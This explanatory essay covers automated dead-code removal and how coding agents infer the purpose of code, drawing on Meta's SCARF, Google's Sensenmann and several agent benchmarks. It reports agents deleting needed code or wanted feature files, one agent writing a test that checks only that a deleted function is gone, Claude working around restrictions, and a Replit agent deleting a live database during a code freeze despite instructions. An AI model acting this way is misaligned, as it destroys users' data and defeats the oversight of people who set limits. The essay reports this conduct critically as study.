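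In one year, Meta's SCARF removed 12.8 million types of data from 21 storage systems. It also deleted more than 100 million lines of code over five years, according to Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023). The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (Shackleton and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar total, 104 million lines, but its wording suggests that this took only one year. Five years is more likely, since two of Meta's posts give that period.

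Some of the deletions were mistakes. Reviewers caught many, usually because the code was used in a way the graph didn't yet cover, but Meta acknowledges that others reached production. It doesn't say how many, so the totals don't show how often SCARF deletes something people need.

### An emergency routine and a nightly report

Records of use are poor evidence about things people rarely need. Suppose engineers run a recovery routine about once every two years, at unpredictable times. The probability that nobody runs it in a given 90 days is e^(−90/730) ≈ 0.88. An engineer who started with even odds that the routine was dead would be only 53% sure after 90 days without a run. She would need almost six years without one to be 95% sure. For a page that normally gets a visitor every day, two weeks without a visitor would be more than enough to reach 95%.

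Blocking access has the same weakness, because it reveals a mistake only if somebody needs the data during the waiting period. The dependency graph can protect a recovery routine that live code calls automatically, but it is less help with one that an engineer has to start by hand.

Google has a similar system, Sensenmann, which proposes more than 1,000 deletions a week and has removed nearly 5% of the company's C++ code. Norman (2023) explains that its dependency graph can identify a library that no program uses, but can't show whether the programs themselves are still needed. His examples of programs that may not be are tools for diagnosing faults in retired systems and programs written for a single data migration.

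An abandoned job can have the opposite problem. For example, a program might read a sales table every night and email a report to a manager who no longer opens it. Code refers to the table and production systems read it, so both of SCARF's sources of evidence indicate that the table is in use. Only someone who knows about the manager can tell that the report is a legacy structure. Meta lets engineers overrule the evidence in such cases, and says engineers more often notice SCARF keeping something unused than failing to recognize that something is in use.

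SCARF therefore checks whether anything still uses a piece of code or data, while Chesterton's test requires finding out why somebody created it. Checking for use is usually enough for an old photo page, which does nothing unless someone visits it. It works less well for safeguards such as a fence, which can still be needed even in a year when no bull tries to cross it.

### Code that developers had already deleted

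A coding agent reads the code, often with no record of who uses it, so it has to work out what each part does.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by taking code that developers had deleted from 34 popular Python projects and putting it back into newer versions. They kept the cases where the old code broke at least one group of tests that had been passing. An agent had to find and remove the restored code without damaging anything else. There were 200 tasks, typically involving about 257 lines across 16 files. Agents had 60 minutes for each task and could not see the final tests.

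The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, fully repaired 23% of the projects. It deleted 76% of the leftover lines on average, but removing most of them often wasn't enough to make every test pass.

Some agents removed code that the project still needed. In 113 of the tasks, at least one test passed at the start, and agents broke one or more of these passing tests in 115 of the 791 runs, or about 15%. In one case, Kimi K3 deleted a function that other code still called, then wrote a passing test that checked only that the function was gone. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the opposite mistake in Jedi. It found an obsolete method for saving an object's state and, instead of deleting it, added a matching method for restoring that state.

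When Yuan and colleagues asked three of the models to repair the software without mentioning cleanup, the agents deleted 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code. They still got about as many failing tests to pass, so they were apparently working around the old code. The researchers treat this as a shortcoming, but it could also be reasonable caution, since Chesterton would advise an agent to leave alone code whose purpose it doesn't know.

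### Deleting a feature to remove its fault

Other agents were much less cautious. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 proposed changes to open-source projects. Each change added a small feature, and most of the defects broke a project rule, such as one requiring a test for every new command. Agents reviewed each change five times alone and five times with an external checker's report, which listed where each violation was and what the repair should achieve.

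| Model | Repaired alone | Deleted part of the new feature, alone | Repaired with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 10% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 25% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 35% | 93% |

The largest model, Fable 5.1, removed a defect by deleting a file, or doing something equivalent, in 44 of 125 runs. The file was new and belonged to the feature under review, which is strong evidence that somebody wanted it. A simple count of remaining defects would have scored these runs as successes.

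Working alone, the models repaired nearly all the defects that were visible in the code itself, such as a renamed function that other code still called by its old name. They did much worse with defects that broke rules about how the project was organised, repairing them in 5 to 19 of 45 runs, compared with 35 to 45 when they had the report. The report supplied both the rule and the location, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

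Wynter's company sells the checker, but the scoring program was separate. The checker also warned agents when they had deleted a new file. Without that warning, Fable 5.1 deleted part of the feature in 17 runs instead of none. It still had the rest of the report, so a description of what was wrong did not reliably stop it from removing something people wanted.

### Rules that nobody mentioned

He and colleagues studied a broader range of unstated rules. They collected 160 rules from six Python projects and checked whether agents followed them in 121 tasks. One project, Jinja, requires a changelog entry for every code change. An agent that added a feature to Jinja passed 171 functional tests and updated the documentation, but didn't add the entry.

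The three models, all small or inexpensive, followed 43% to 52% of the rules that their instructions left out. They followed 88% to 96% of the rules about how the software behaves, but only 25% to 34% of those about tests, documentation and style. One likely reason is that an agent often has to preserve existing behaviour to make its own feature work, but can finish the feature without updating the changelog.

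He and colleagues then built RepoNorm, which examines a project in advance and writes notes for the agents. It reads the written guides and looks for patterns in the code. In Jinja, for example, several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. RepoNorm might start with a rule that every function that reduces a list to one value should do this. Because "sum" returns zero for an empty list and "join" returns empty text, it narrows the rule to functions that pick one item from the list, such as "first" and "random".

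With these notes, the agents followed 50% to 61% of the unstated rules. In a sample of the notes, 86% were correct, so about one in seven could have misled an agent.

Agents also copy what they find nearby. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four agents add a function to a small program where either of two designs would work, such as storing an ID as a number or as text. With no examples to follow, the agents chose the same design in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing examples used the other design, they switched to it in 359 of 360 runs.

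The agents had instructions to follow the project's conventions, so some copying was to be expected. But they followed three examples in closely related files 96% of the time, compared with 4% for three examples elsewhere in the project. A written rule that took priority over the existing code worked in 59 of 60 runs, while an example of the new design worked in 38.

If agents have copied one programmer's arbitrary choice into nine more files, a later reader should be as wary of inferring a goal from those files as from the ten neighbours' high plate shelves.

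Written rules can be out of date too. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026), 40 small projects each had an instruction file that contradicted the existing code, for instance on how to report progress. Two agents followed the outdated file in 90% of their choices. One, Claude Code, pointed out the contradiction in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. The other, Codex CLI, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

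When Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own instructions saying that existing code takes priority, the share of agents' choices that matched the code rose from 4% to 91%. In their projects, whenever the rules file and the code conflicted, the file was out of date. If a rules file forbids storing passwords as plain text but the old code does so, the added sentence could lead an agent to repeat the mistake.

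### What the change history adds

Developers usually keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which records each change with its date, its author and a short message. A programmer can often look up when a line appeared and what else changed with it. Most rooms have no such record. Without one, RLSP had to account for every path Alice might have taken past the vase and assume a single length of time for all her activity.

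The record can also show when a reason stopped applying. Xu and Wu used it to find that for 13 days after the company Supabase moved its dashboard from version 18 of the programming library React to version 19, a file for agents still listed version 18. It would be much harder to tell from a bedroom when its owner stopped wanting an exercise bike.

The most useful entries in a commit history may be those that show someone removing code and then having to restore it. Suppose a developer deleted an odd two-second delay in March and another restored it two days later with the message "payments failing again". An agent reading that history has evidence that payments depend on the delay, and doesn't need to delete it again to find out. A message such as "small fixes" would help much less, and even a clear message records only the reason its author chose to give.

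RepoNorm uses a project's history as evidence of what its developers intended. For example, when Jinja's developers reorganised some of their functions, they carried the "undefined" result over to the new versions, which suggests that they meant to keep it. He et al. don't let RepoNorm accept or reject a rule on historical evidence alone, because the code may have changed since.

It is less clear whether coding agents benefit from the history. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told four Qwen models to read a file's history before editing it. One model's score rose by 17%, but some of the histories included later changes that could reveal the answer. When the researchers removed this information, all four models scored lower. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a well-organised history, together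 with the results of a search for the change that caused a fault, helped several models make repairs. It also warns that agents given a history may not use it.

Yuan and colleagues removed the history from the projects they gave to agents and set every file to the same date. This stopped agents from looking up the answer, but it also means that they achieved their 23% success rate under harder conditions than most programmers face.

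Names and comments help, but an agent can rely on them too much. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents did noticeably better when the names in the code were left unchanged, which suggests that the agents were partly reading the names instead of working out what the code did.

Tests are harder to misread because they show exactly which behaviour somebody decided to check, but they don't cover everything people need. In one case from *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026), an agent and the original developers each updated a program for Python 3, and both versions passed the tests. Only the developers' version kept an old name working throughout the file. Later code used that name, so when an agent built on the earlier agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed. The comparison somewhat favours the developers,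 since whoever wrote the later code was building on their version.

Agents in these experiments had no one to ask, so the results don't show how much asking would have helped. The closest evidence comes from Wynter's checker, which showed agents rules they might otherwise have had to ask about. A household robot can often ask the person whose shelf it is filling. A coding agent can at least find a name to try in the code's history, but the only person who knew the answer may have left the company.

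### Knowing what a barrier is for and respecting it

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, reportedly deleted a company's live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) says the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and despite repeated instructions. According to an AI Incident Database entry listed in *SNARE* (2026), the loss included 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a May 2026 post on a developers' forum described an agent wiping another database in nine seconds, though a forum post is weak evidence.

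People had told the Replit agent not to make changes, so it didn't need to infer their wishes from old code. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports cases in which Claude mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent may know what a restriction is for and still work around it to finish its task.

Understanding a barrier can even make it easier to justify bypassing it. Suppose an agent knows that a limit on requests protects a server from overload. It may decide that ten more requests can't do harm, without knowing that 500 other agents have reached the same conclusion. An agent that stopped at the limit and asked would do better, even if it didn't know why the limit was there.

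Engineers therefore need separate protection for each kind of failure. Comments, tests and a change history can help an agent that doesn't know why something exists. To guard against an agent that knows but ignores an instruction, engineers can withhold permission to delete live data or have the agent work on a copy. Meta's waiting periods and backups help in both cases because they give people time to undo a deletion.
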